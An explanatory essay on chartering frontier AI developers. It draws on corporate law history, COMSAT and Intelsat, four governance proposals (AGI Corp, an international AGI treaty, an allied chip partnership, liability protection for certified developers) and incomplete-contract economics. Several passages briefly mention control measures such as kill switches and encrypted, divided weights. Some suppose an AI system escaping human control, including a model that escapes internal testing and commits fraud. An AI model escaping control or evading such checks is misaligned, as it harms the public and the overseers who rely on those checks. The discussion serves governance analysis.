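# Hybrid public-private charters as a governance model for frontier AI development

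## What a public-private charter is

A hybrid public-private charter is a legal act by which a state gives a privately financed company special powers or protection and asks for public duties in return. European crowns granted such charters for overseas trade, American states for canals and turnpikes, and the US Congress for banks, mortgage finance and satellites. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, proposed a federal charter for the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. (The Center for American Progress, a US policy institute, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark", since each generation of models pushes the frontier along.)

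Developing frontier AI costs more than donors will give. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019, as Frazier recounts, its leaders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and they set up a for-profit subsidiary. Investors expect a return, and the safe decision, such as holding a model back for months of further tests, will sometimes reduce it. Can the law bind a company that needs private capital to put public safety first while it builds frontier AI? Such duties once had a place in the purpose clause of a company's charter, but company law loosened that clause over the 19th century.

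### Charters granted one by one

A charter creates a corporation, a legal person that can own property, sign contracts, sue and outlive its founders. Medieval churches valued this because land owned by a corporate body did not pass to a bishop's heirs. An artificial person also needs someone to act for it, so charters set up governing bodies, such as the Dutch East India Company's council of seventeen. Charters also gave the corporation a purpose. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* (Pollman, 2021) argues that the purpose clause kept long ventures on course as members came and went, when no general company law supplied default rules.

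Until the 19th century, a crown or legislature granted each business charter by a special act. The founders petitioned, and the sovereign decided what to grant and on what terms. American legislatures gave transport companies monopolies, the power to take land and the right to set tolls, and expected them to build public works with private money.

Two remedies enforced the purpose clause. Under the doctrine of *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"), an act outside the stated purpose was void, or shareholders could have it set aside. The state could also use *quo warranto*, a proceeding to challenge a company's authority to act, to revoke the charter of a company that abused or neglected its privileges. Kaja's *Refraiming Corporate Purpose* uses the Massachusetts Bay Company to show that companies did lose their charters for going beyond their purposes.

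*The Asking Price of Incorporation* (Kaja, 2026) treats the public purpose as what the Crown asked for in return for incorporation. Kaja read 260 British royal charters, about a quarter of all those issued since 1155, and coded their terms. Among the charters of banks and trading companies, geographical reach was one of the best predictors of whether the Crown kept a right to revoke the charter or to claim assets, often gold or silver. Kaja interprets this as the Crown demanding more where it expected more profit. The evidence is correlational, and it leans towards institutions that survived to keep their papers (107 of the 260 charters belong to educational bodies). Still, the basic picture of a bargain fits the American charters too.

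### How purpose clauses lost their force

The bargain invited corruption. Monarchs and then state legislatures handed out charters to political favourites, as the historians Lamoreaux and Novak describe in their *Introduction* to a history of the American corporation. The remedy was general incorporation, a standing law under which anyone who met the same conditions could form a company. Connecticut's act of 1837 covered manufacturing, mining and "any other lawful business", while Pennsylvania's act of 1836 required the attorney general and the governor to examine each application. Pollman reports that by 1875 the general laws tended to admit all lawful businesses. But Hilt (2017), in *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*, found that some general laws were highly restrictive, and that states without one often granted special charters freely.

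Businesses had their own reasons to want broader charter purposes. Courts applied *ultra vires* inconsistently, and shareholders who want only a profit have little reason to care which line of business it comes from. The Pennsylvania Railroad, whose charter covered rail transport within one state, got the legislature to charter a holding company with general purposes and used it to buy lines in other states. Today a Delaware company can state its purpose as any lawful business, and most state it about that broadly. The remaining limit is a duty of legality, which forbids directors from choosing to break the law even when that would be profitable, but requires nothing beyond what the law outside the charter requires.

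Britain made the same change with an act of 1844 that let founders form a company by registration and an act of 1855 that let them obtain limited liability the same way. Kaja scored each royal charter from 0 to 7 for its value to the company holding it, and the average fell from 2.77 before 1856 to 2.12 afterwards. Kaja attributes much of the fall to selection. Once a cheaper route existed, profit-seeking companies stopped applying for royal charters, and most of the bodies that still applied already had a public purpose. Similarly, if AI developers can incorporate in Delaware instead, a demanding charter will probably attract the developers that need it least.

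### From ordinary company to state agency

Several forms of organization between an ordinary company and a government department mix private and public features. *The Quasi Government* (2011), the Congressional Research Service's standard American survey, arranges federal hybrids by their distance from the executive branch and warns that the lines between categories are not sharply defined. The table extends that scale to companies with no federal tie.

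| Form | Example | Who owns it | Who appoints the board | Who bears its losses | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Kickstarter, a crowdfunding company | Private stockholders | Stockholders | Stockholders and creditors | Board and stockholders |
| Company controlled by a foundation | OpenAI since 2025 | A nonprofit foundation, investors and employees | The foundation | The owners and creditors | Board and stockholders |
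| Government-sponsored enterprise | Fannie Mae before 2008 | Private shareholders | Shareholders elect a majority | Shareholders in law, taxpayers in the event | Congress |
| Mixed-ownership company | Second Bank of the United States, 1816–1836 | Private investors four-fifths, federal government one-fifth | Shareholders elect 20 directors, the president appoints 5 | Both, in proportion to their shares | Congress and the president, by refusing to renew the charter |
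| Government corporation | Tennessee Valley Authority, a power utility | Federal government | The president, with the Senate's consent | Customers and the federal government | Congress |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The Delaware Code requires its directors to balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. Practical Law (2020), a reference service for lawyers, notes that the benefit has no priority over the other interests. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), a director owes no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the benefit. The form also has no equivalent of the old power to revoke a company's charter for straying from its purpose, and Kaja points out that a controlling shareholder could convert the company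 back into an ordinary one.

Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must normally seek the best price, a rule known as the *Revlon* standard. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided on July 29, 2026, a Delaware court held that it could not apply this standard to a public benefit corporation, because the law requires the directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests. *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the decision as the first on this point. Directors of a public benefit corporation may therefore turn down the highest bid for the sake of safety, but the ruling does not require them to.

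A government-sponsored enterprise gets its charter from the national legislature. Under the statutory definition that the Congressional Research Service reproduces, it has private shareholders, who elect most of its board, and it lends or guarantees loans for limited purposes. It cannot commit the government financially, but lenders have assumed that the government would back it anyway, which is why the table gives two answers for Fannie Mae's losses.

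Mixed ownership is rarer in the United States than the U.S. Code suggests. The Code lists the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as a mixed-ownership corporation, although it has no private shareholders. The federal government held shares in the two Banks of the United States early in the republic, but an 1819 Supreme Court ruling brought the practice into question, and the government mostly avoided it afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations*.

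A government corporation, at the public end of the range, is an agency in corporate form that sells a service and is meant to cover most of its costs. Congress created each of the 17 that existed in 2011 by a separate act, because there is no general federal incorporation law. In *Lebron* (1995), a case about the passenger railroad Amtrak, the Supreme Court held that a government corporation remains governmental even if legislation calls it private. A charter that gave the state lasting control of an AI company's board might therefore subject the company to constitutional limits, including those on government interference with speech.

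A charter does not guarantee much by itself. The Congressional Research Service (2013) traces congressional charters back to 1791, and many of them are honorary. Nearly a hundred patriotic, charitable and educational bodies hold honorary charters, which give them no federal powers or money and bring hardly any supervision. Barney Frank, then chairman of the responsible House subcommittee, stopped considering requests for them in 1992 and called them "a nuisance". A closer precedent for AI is the Communications Satellite Corporation, which Congress chartered in 1962 as a for-profit company with private stockholders to develop a new technology.

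### Where the AI developers stand

None of the leading AI developers has a special charter from a national legislature. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary business corporation, as are Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are public benefit corporations with unusual control rights. A foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and two states attached safety conditions to the company's restructuring. A trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. In a typical venture-backed start-up, by contrast, investors take board seats and often hold most of the votes (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). But OpenAI and Anthropic designed most of their arrangements themselves, under state law, and gave nothing special in return for the corporate form. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*,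 observes that the United States had no registration regime for AI models, only the ordinary business registration required of any company.

### What a hybrid would add to regulation

Regulation has still grown quickly. By the summer of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws. That June, the federal government in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats these actions as de facto licensing. Yet according to the group, no law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

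A legislature could fill that gap with an ordinary statute, so the case for a hybrid needs another basis. The strongest is probably that a charter can govern how directors make decisions. A regulator writes rules for situations it can foresee and relies on what the company chooses or is required to disclose. Directors may see ambiguous test results in the week before a launch, with a competitor close behind, and have to decide whether to proceed. A safety duty in the charter would legally require them to put public safety ahead of profit in specified decisions, including this one, even where no rule covers it.

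The other possible advantage of a charter is the leverage it gives the state. Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, notes in *Originalist or original* that early corporations were few and their charters restrictive, so there was little need for outside regulation. The state could attach conditions to a charter that the company wanted, and could later revoke it. Licences can provide similar leverage without a new kind of company. Under a registration scheme that Hadfield and two co-authors proposed in 2023, the government could stop the deployment of a model by suspending its registration. Frazier also argues for a federal charter on administrative grounds, because one well-funded national authority, rather than state attorneys general with limited resources, would review the structure of AI companies.

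Defenders of hybrids say that private managers are more flexible than agencies and that private money spares the public budget. They can cite the Congressional Research Service, which judged the government-sponsored enterprises "remarkably successful" at their original task of creating a national market for mortgage credit. Critics whom the Service cites object that shareholders and managers collect the profits, while taxpayers, who have no say in the company, bear the losses if it fails. State backing also lowers the company's cost of taking risks, which gives it reason to take more of them. If the company were an AI developer, the public at risk would include people whom a dangerous model could harm, and a Treasury bailout would do little to help them.

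Critics also doubt that managers can serve both the government and their shareholders. The US Enrichment Corporation, which enriched uranium, is a useful case because it kept its public tasks when its legal form changed. Congress set it up as a government corporation under a 1992 act, and a share sale in July 1998 made it private. Congress still wanted it to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads at above-market prices, and by October 1999 the company was asking Congress for relief, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June 1999 its board had also cancelled a laser enrichment technology on which the Department of Energy had spent more than $2 billion. The directors judged that the technology would not be profitable, and because the company was private, they were entitled to act on that judgement. Their decision dismayed department officials.

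## What the state grants, what it asks for, and the proposals for AI

The directors who cancelled the laser programme broke no duty. When a charter does impose a duty, its force depends largely on what the company would lose by breaking it. Any regulated company can face fines, but the state may also be able to take back what it granted a chartered company.

The best-known grant is a monopoly, such as the East India Company's on English trade with Asia. An AI equivalent would be a law that lets only one company train models above a certain size. A state can also offer tax relief, cheap credit or protection from lawsuits. It can waive antitrust law so that developers may merge or agree to slow down. It can share secret intelligence about attempts to steal a company's models and help with the physical inputs to training, above all advanced chips and electricity.

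Some of these grants are more useful than others for enforcing a company's duties. A developer needs power every day and new chips every year or two, so a state that controls the supply can respond soon after a breach. The state cannot take back secret information once a company has learned it, and a merger is hard to undo. Credit is often cheap because lenders believe the state would rescue the company, and officials cannot end that belief simply by deciding to. A monopoly may lose its value when a substitute appears, even if the state does nothing.

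In return, states have asked for service to unprofitable customers, equal access, price limits and a share of the proceeds. A state could ask an AI developer to test its models before release, protect them from theft and let officials halt a deployment. These demands compete, because price limits and profit shares reduce what economists call charter value, the future profit a company would lose if it lost its charter. That gives the company less reason to keep its safety duty, so a state that mainly wants safety should probably ask for little else.

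### COMSAT and Intelsat

COMSAT, the satellite company that Congress chartered in 1962, is probably the fullest American example of this exchange for a new technology. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it planned a global satellite system. The medium-altitude satellites it was working on needed costly ground stations, and most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe. But the Kennedy administration also wanted to reach poor countries, as part of its contest with the Soviet Union. The Defense Department favoured private ownership, which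 it thought would be quicker, while the State and Justice departments favoured public ownership. The administration settled on a private company with some state influence.

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* gave COMSAT help that a private rival could not easily buy. The government controlled the rockets at the time, and the act directed NASA to cooperate in research and to launch the company's satellites for payment. COMSAT gained a legal monopoly only two years later, through an international agreement whose members committed to a single global system.

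In return, COMSAT had to serve all authorised telephone and telegraph carriers on equal terms and at reasonable charges. The FCC had to ensure that savings from satellites reached customers through lower rates. The commission also approved the company's technical designs, its loans and any shares after the first issue. If the secretary of state advised that the national interest required a link to a particular country, the FCC had to start proceedings to make COMSAT provide one.

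Congress also divided control of the 15-member board. The carriers elected six directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, which kept AT&T from filling all six carrier seats. *Public Law 91-3* changed the election rules in 1969 but kept the three presidential seats.

COMSAT's enforcement clause resembled the old proceeding of *quo warranto*. If the company acted, or threatened to act, against the purposes Congress had declared, the attorney general could ask a federal court to stop it, even if it had broken no specific rule. Congress also reserved the right to amend or repeal the act at any time. An AI charter could copy the enforcement clause almost word for word. But COMSAT's purposes mostly suited its business. Congress wanted a global system "as expeditiously as practicable",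 and wider coverage brought in more traffic. A safety duty would often require a company to wait, so COMSAT's record is weak evidence that the same clause would stop the launch of a profitable AI model.

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the global system, and COMSAT managed it for them. Each country's votes depended on its expected use, estimated from telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. The founders capped the total vote of new members at 17%, so that the US share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes in addition to the US share, which the United States could get only with some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement.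 Canada, Japan and Australia together held that much, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. As an intergovernmental body, it had tax privileges that US companies did not, according to *Historical Tax Treatment of INTELSAT*, a study by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

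US negotiators had expected to lose power as other countries caught up. In 1964 they agreed to renegotiate later in return for control over early choices, such as the type of satellite. The new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US vote at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979 and created a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

Intelsat's monopoly then weakened as it faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It had to cut prices in rich countries and, because its rules forbade price discrimination, in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The duty of equal treatment therefore cost Intelsat more as competition grew. Rich members no longer saw much reason to support the arrangement, and the end of the Cold War had removed much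 of the American motive. In 2001 the members transferred the satellites and customer contracts to a private company, also called Intelsat.

### Which duties outlived the monopoly

Many of the FCC's powers over COMSAT ended in March 2000. A note in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* lists the lapsed provisions, which include the FCC's duty to pass savings on to customers, its power to compel service to a foreign country and its control over the company's borrowing.

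The privatised Intelsat kept three duties, at least on paper: to maintain global coverage, to give customers non-discriminatory access and to serve "lifeline" customers, countries with few resources that depended on its satellites. The original treaty organisation, now called ITSO, remained to supervise these duties. According to ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the company received the satellites and the use of the members' orbital positions in return for performing the three duties.

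From 2019, Intelsat refused to fund ITSO and stopped supplying some of the data it had agreed to provide. ITSO began arbitration, but Intelsat's bankruptcy suspended the case. For 2025, ITSO reported that it was "unable to assess" whether the company had fully met its duties. Relations improved after another satellite operator, SES, bought Intelsat in July 2025 and agreed to fund ITSO through fiscal year 2028. SES is still bound by the three duties.

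The lifeline duty has fared worst. It remains in the treaty, but ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) records that the contract to carry it out is no longer in force. ITSO's *Contribution from Coordinator on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2026), a rough working paper, reports that some people in the industry regard the duty as a "ball and chain" because Intelsat's competitors have no such obligation. ITSO's *AP 41 WG Meeting 3 Final Report* (2026) shows that the members were still discussing how to enforce the company's promises.

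ITSO has limited leverage over Intelsat because its members handed over the most valuable grant, the use of their orbital positions, at the start. An amendment in force since 2017 lets other operators use those positions, but only if Intelsat goes bankrupt or leaves them unused, so Intelsat could withhold data and still keep them.

The US government had more success when it withheld benefits until its conditions were met. Congress ordered Intelsat's privatisation in 2000, and the FCC kept the company out of direct-to-home television and some other services until the former owners had sold down their stakes. SpaceNews (2005) reported that four private equity firms bought out the former owners in January 2005 and that the FCC lifted the restriction that April. An AI charter could similarly grant its benefits in stages, with each stage starting only after the developer had met its duties for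 the previous one.

### Four bargains for AI developers

Several writers have proposed exchanges of this kind for AI, some of them for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people can. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a protected company called AGI Corp. MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) turns the lessons of Intelsat into a draft treaty. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) sets out four institutions, including a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes leaving developers as ordinary companies and offering them legal protection in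 return for meeting safety standards.

| Proposal | What the developer gets | What it owes | What it loses if it breaks the safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Corp | Subsidies, tax breaks, antitrust waivers, limits on rivals, a promise of no nationalisation | Compliance with safety law, stronger internal oversight | Permission to develop or sell a model, if the government acts; no grant lapses automatically |
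| International project | Funding for much larger training runs, a ban on frontier training elsewhere | Testing, agreed safety policies, release only when members approve | Possibly its contract |
| Allied partnership | Chips, land, permits, energy, state security | Risk assessments, tests before, during and after training | Probably its supply of the newest chips |
| Private certification | Protection from claims over users' misuse | A certifier's standards, yearly audits | The legal protection |

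### AGI Corp

In Bostrom's model, investors from around the world, including governments, buy shares in one or more AI companies. AGI Corp is the version with a single leading company. The main safety argument for this version is that a developer far ahead of its rivals can stop for months to test safeguards with less risk of losing its lead. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

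The US government could still block an unsafe product, or halt development until the company met certain standards. However, none of the company's privileges depends on its safety record. Bostrom also wants governments to promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively, ideally in laws and treaties. The company could put data centres abroad to make seizure harder. He also suggests giving foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that the American data centres would stop unless enough of those governments kept sending approval.

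These protections exist because rival powers will invest in AGI Corp, instead of racing against it, only if they trust the United States not to seize it. But they would also protect a company that had broken its safety duty. Bostrom would presumably answer that the government gives up the power to seize the company but can still regulate it. That distinction may be hard to maintain for a company with one main product, since a long halt ordered by regulators could cost its investors almost as much as nationalisation.

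Bostrom also mentions that foreign governments could sue AGI Corp for neglecting its mission if it were a public benefit corporation. This remedy looks weak because directors of a Delaware corporation don't owe outsiders a duty to pursue its mission. A government would probably have to sue as a shareholder, and the directors could reply that they had balanced safety against profit.

Critics have objected that Bostrom offers little to stop an AI system from escaping human control. One reply is that all the rival models share this problem. Another is that either AGI Corp or the government could veto a dangerous model. Bostrom also accepts that ordinary rule-making might be too slow, and suggests regular meetings with a government task force or officials placed inside the company. The second veto helps if the government can disagree with the company, but a government that had held back the company's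 rivals and come to rely on its models for defence would have its own reasons to let the company proceed.

### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar present Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. They left enforcement to future work, so they do not specify in their 2025 report what a developer would lose. MacAskill's January 2026 draft treaty is more concrete, although he expects many of its details to be wrong.

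The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Member countries would ban other training runs above 10^27 calculations unless the project approved them. Before any release, the models would need extensive tests for loss of control and for their potential to help terrorists.

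The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders would share 15%, and countries that followed the project's rules would share 10%. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages. Votes would depend on equity, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model or which company to hire, would need two-thirds of the votes, which the founders could just reach with their combined 67%.

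But companies that buy equity get no votes, and the draft does not specify what happens to the votes their shares would have carried. If companies bought the whole 23% and those votes dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary of the proposal also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty text omits this safeguard. Restoring it would matter more than small changes to the percentages. In either version, the United States could block any decision, including one to enforce the treaty against itself.

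The stronger checks on the United States are technical. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders. Nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

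A developer that broke its safety duty could lose its contract, though the draft does not make this automatic. The loss would be severe because the project would own the models, unless the members decided to pass on the rights, and the ban on outside training would prevent the company from carrying on alone. The same ban would also make the company harder to replace, because its former competitors would fall behind. Intelsat did replace COMSAT as manager, but the handover lasted until 1979, six years after the agreements took effect. Hiring several companies, which the draft allows, would make the threat of replacement more credible.

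MacAskill also borrows Intelsat's two stages. The first treaty would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. With satellites, the United States could give up some control once it had made the important early choices. But if control of the first AGI systems brought a lasting advantage, renegotiating five years later might be too late for the other members. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that the United States may be less willing to give up control if it expects its dominance to grow.

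### Chips as the condition

Belfield's partnership would start with a pilot. The United States and its allies would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a large computing cluster and train a frontier model there with private partners. If the pilot went well, they would repeat the process with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years. Chipmakers might eventually sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership. Developers outside it could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models.

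Of the four proposals, this one has the strongest threat against a developer that breaks its duty. Belfield's plan for domestic regulation also depends on a company that refused oversight being unable to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. The grant also comes up for renewal with every generation, while ITSO had no such renewal once its members had handed over the satellites.

The state can both help AI developers with security and require it of them. RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of AI models from level 1 to level 5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, which should stop most criminal gangs, while protection against states takes level 4 or 5. Reaching those levels can require intrusive staff vetting and limits on hiring foreigners. A company that adopted such measures alone would struggle to recruit, and some of the measures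 would be unlawful without a government order. Developers would therefore benefit if the government helped them with security and imposed the same requirements on their competitors.

The threat to withhold chips has two weaknesses. First, a company would keep the chips it already has, and Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would lose much of its purpose if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large clusters less necessary. The second weakness is political. Withholding chips would work well against outsiders, but the companies inside the partnership would be building the government's own model, so stopping them would also stop the project meant to keep the United States ahead of China.

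Allies might object in such a case, but they would have less formal power than in Intelsat. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and only consult the others, who could withdraw if they disagreed. Withdrawal could hurt, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry. But withdrawing over a single safety test would be drastic, and Intelsat's 12.5% rule let allies object without leaving.

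### Protection from lawsuits

Ball's proposal is the easiest to combine with existing companies. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards would be protected from tort lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. Ball would apply the standards to the whole company because developers now update their models almost weekly, and a rule tied to one model soon goes out of date. The same argument supports putting a safety duty in a company's charter.

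The certifier can end a developer's protection for non-compliance, and the protection does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. If the certifier is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients then lose their protection. Developers therefore have reason to avoid a lax certifier, since another client's accident could lead to the loss of their own protection. Ball calls revocation "a blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. If one certifier covered most of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence at all.

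A developer that left the scheme would face the same law as everyone else, so how much it would lose depends on the courts. If they rarely held developers liable for misuse, the protection would be worth little, and so would the threat to withdraw it. Ball's protection also excludes harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud by a model that escaped during internal testing. That exclusion is sensible because it keeps ordinary liability in place for a serious loss of control, but it also means the scheme offers no extra reward for preventing one.

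Under the grant Ball proposes, people harmed by misuse could no longer recover damages from a certified developer unless its conduct was reckless or worse. Ball defends this by arguing that a telephone company does not pay for frauds committed by phone, and that AI will be a similarly basic technology. Ball adds that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, and argues that audits can prevent harm. Ball also considers a compromise that would keep the full protection only for smaller accidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage.

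### Spreading the technology and concentrating power

Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, which was part of its appeal to the Europeans. An AI project that did the same could spread dangerous capabilities, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. MacAskill and Hadshar raised this problem in 2025 without solving it, and suggested full technical access for a few founders and limited access for other members. MacAskill's proposal to encrypt the weights follows that idea. Belfield would let users access the model through a controlled online service, or transfer it to licensed organisations under monitoring, much as enrichment plants send uranium to power stations.

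The proposals differ most over China. Belfield would exclude it because of the risk of espionage. MacAskill would invite it to join as an ordinary member, and Bostrom would let rival powers buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Shareholders can receive profits without seeing a model's weights, so Bostrom's version probably reveals the least relative to the cooperation it offers. Profits alone probably would not persuade China to slow its own programme, and Bostrom expects only a modest effect at present.

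A single project would also concentrate power. MacAskill lists this among the main reasons to prefer well-regulated private companies, but still tentatively favours an international project because it could allow time for safety work. Belfield replies that rising costs had already left only four or five companies able to compete at the frontier, so the partnership would reduce perhaps four projects to one. The partnership would need oversight by Congress and the courts.

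Bostrom answers with the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything. World stock ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score 0.96. By this measure, ownership of a company open to investors everywhere would be slightly more equal than ownership of a US government project.

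The comparison works better for profits than for control. In Bostrom's example of how AGI Corp might divide its votes, some shares carry one vote and others, which might go to the founders, carry 1,000. If one share in every thousand carried 1,000 votes, the holders of that 0.1% would outvote everyone else. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but the model doesn't guarantee it. Ball's scheme largely avoids this problem by leaving several developers in competition, but a developer that paused for safety could then lose its place to one that did not.

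## Writing a safety duty that binds a company

A threat to cut off a developer's chips or legal protection is useful only if someone can tell when the developer has broken its safety duty. That depends on the duty's wording, which is hard to get right. The drafters of a charter cannot list the hazards of models that nobody has built yet, and they cannot specify a required level of safety because they have no good way to measure it. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract.

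### Harm that no contract covers

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models the choice between a service the government runs and one it pays a company to run. The main example is prisons, but the paper notes that any regulatory policy can count as an incomplete contract, so the model also fits a charter. If a contract could cover every contingency, the government would get the same result either way. Ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

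In the model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs. The effort saves c(e) but does harm b(e) by lowering quality. Both sides can see the harm but could not prove it in court, so no contract can forbid it. A private owner keeps the whole saving, bears none of the harm and needs nobody's permission. The owner therefore adds effort until the last unit saves only what it costs, where c′(e) = 1. Society would be better off if the owner stopped earlier, where the saving minus the harm from the last unit equals its cost, or c′(e) − b′(e) = 1.

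In an example with invented numbers, an AI developer puts effort *e* into shortening its safety tests. The saving is c(e) = 4√e, the harm is b(e) = 2√e, and the effort costs e.

| Who chooses | Effort e | Saving | Harm | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who bears none of the harm | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Owner who bears half of the harm | 2.25 | 6 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Best choice for society | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

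An owner who bears none of the harm makes a profit of 4 and causes 4 in harm to everyone else. An owner who bears half the harm achieves three-quarters of the possible gain, so a safety duty might do a lot of good even if courts enforced it only some of the time.

That hopeful result depends on the numbers. Hart and colleagues assume that extra cost-cutting never does more harm than it saves, and they acknowledge that a prison that failed to train its guards could break this assumption. Skipped tests on a dangerous model could break it too. If the harm in the illustration were 6√e, the best choice would be no cost-cutting at all. The owner who bears no harm would still choose e = 4, for a net loss of 8, and one who bears half would choose 0.25, for a net loss of 1.25. In an accident that cost more than the company is worth, limited liability could also keep the owner's share well below half.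 (The original model has harm growing at least in proportion to effort. The square root here just keeps the arithmetic simple.)

The evidence from prisons is limited but suggestive. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state put little weight on the gap because the prisons may have counted injuries differently. At a private detention centre in New Jersey, the contract specified what kinds of workers to hire, but the company hired former warehouse guards without breaching it. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. A charter that required "qualified safety staff" would give an AI developer similar freedom over whom to hire.

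Competition sometimes solves the problem, because customers who notice poor quality go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues expect this to work better for schools than for hospitals, since patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. AI customers are probably more like patients, and many of the people a dangerous model could hurt would not be customers.

### The case against the state

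A state manager needs the government's permission to cut costs, so the government can consider any harm before the cut happens. But the manager also has to share the gains from any good idea with the government, and gets even less if the government could carry out the idea with someone else. State managers therefore put less effort into new ideas, including ideas for improving the service.

Suppose the developer in the illustration can also put effort i into inventing better safety tests, which brings a benefit of 4√i at a cost of i. The best choice is i = 4, for a net gain of 4. A private owner has to negotiate with the government to get paid for better tests and receives half of the benefit, so the owner chooses i = 1, for a net gain of 3. The cost-cutting added nothing, so the total under private ownership is 3. Under state ownership, the total is 3.75 if the government cannot replace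 the manager. But if the government could get half the value of the manager's ideas without the manager, the total falls to about 2.2, which is less than under private ownership.

By similar reasoning, Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation matters a lot. They would keep the armed forces public, partly because a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason. With a private army, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late. Frontier AI has features of both cases. Safety research needs a lot of invention, but nobody can yet specify how a safe model must perform, and a breach may become clear only after release. Drafters can partly address this by making the duty enforceable before any harm occurs, as Congress did when it let the attorney general sue COMSAT over a threatened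 violation.

### Pay that pulls the other way

Even directors who take a safety duty seriously depend on employees whose pay may reward something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. A stronger reward for a measured task draws attention away from the others. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it, and sometimes a fixed wage is best even when part of the work can be measured well. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a school caught a South Carolina teacher who had given students the answers to improve her rating.

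An AI company can measure revenue, launch dates and scores on capability tests, but it cannot count the accidents that careful testing prevented. Shares and bonuses therefore reward a launch much more reliably than a delay. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) makes the related point that, for a company as a whole, a public benefit is likely to be much harder to measure than profits.

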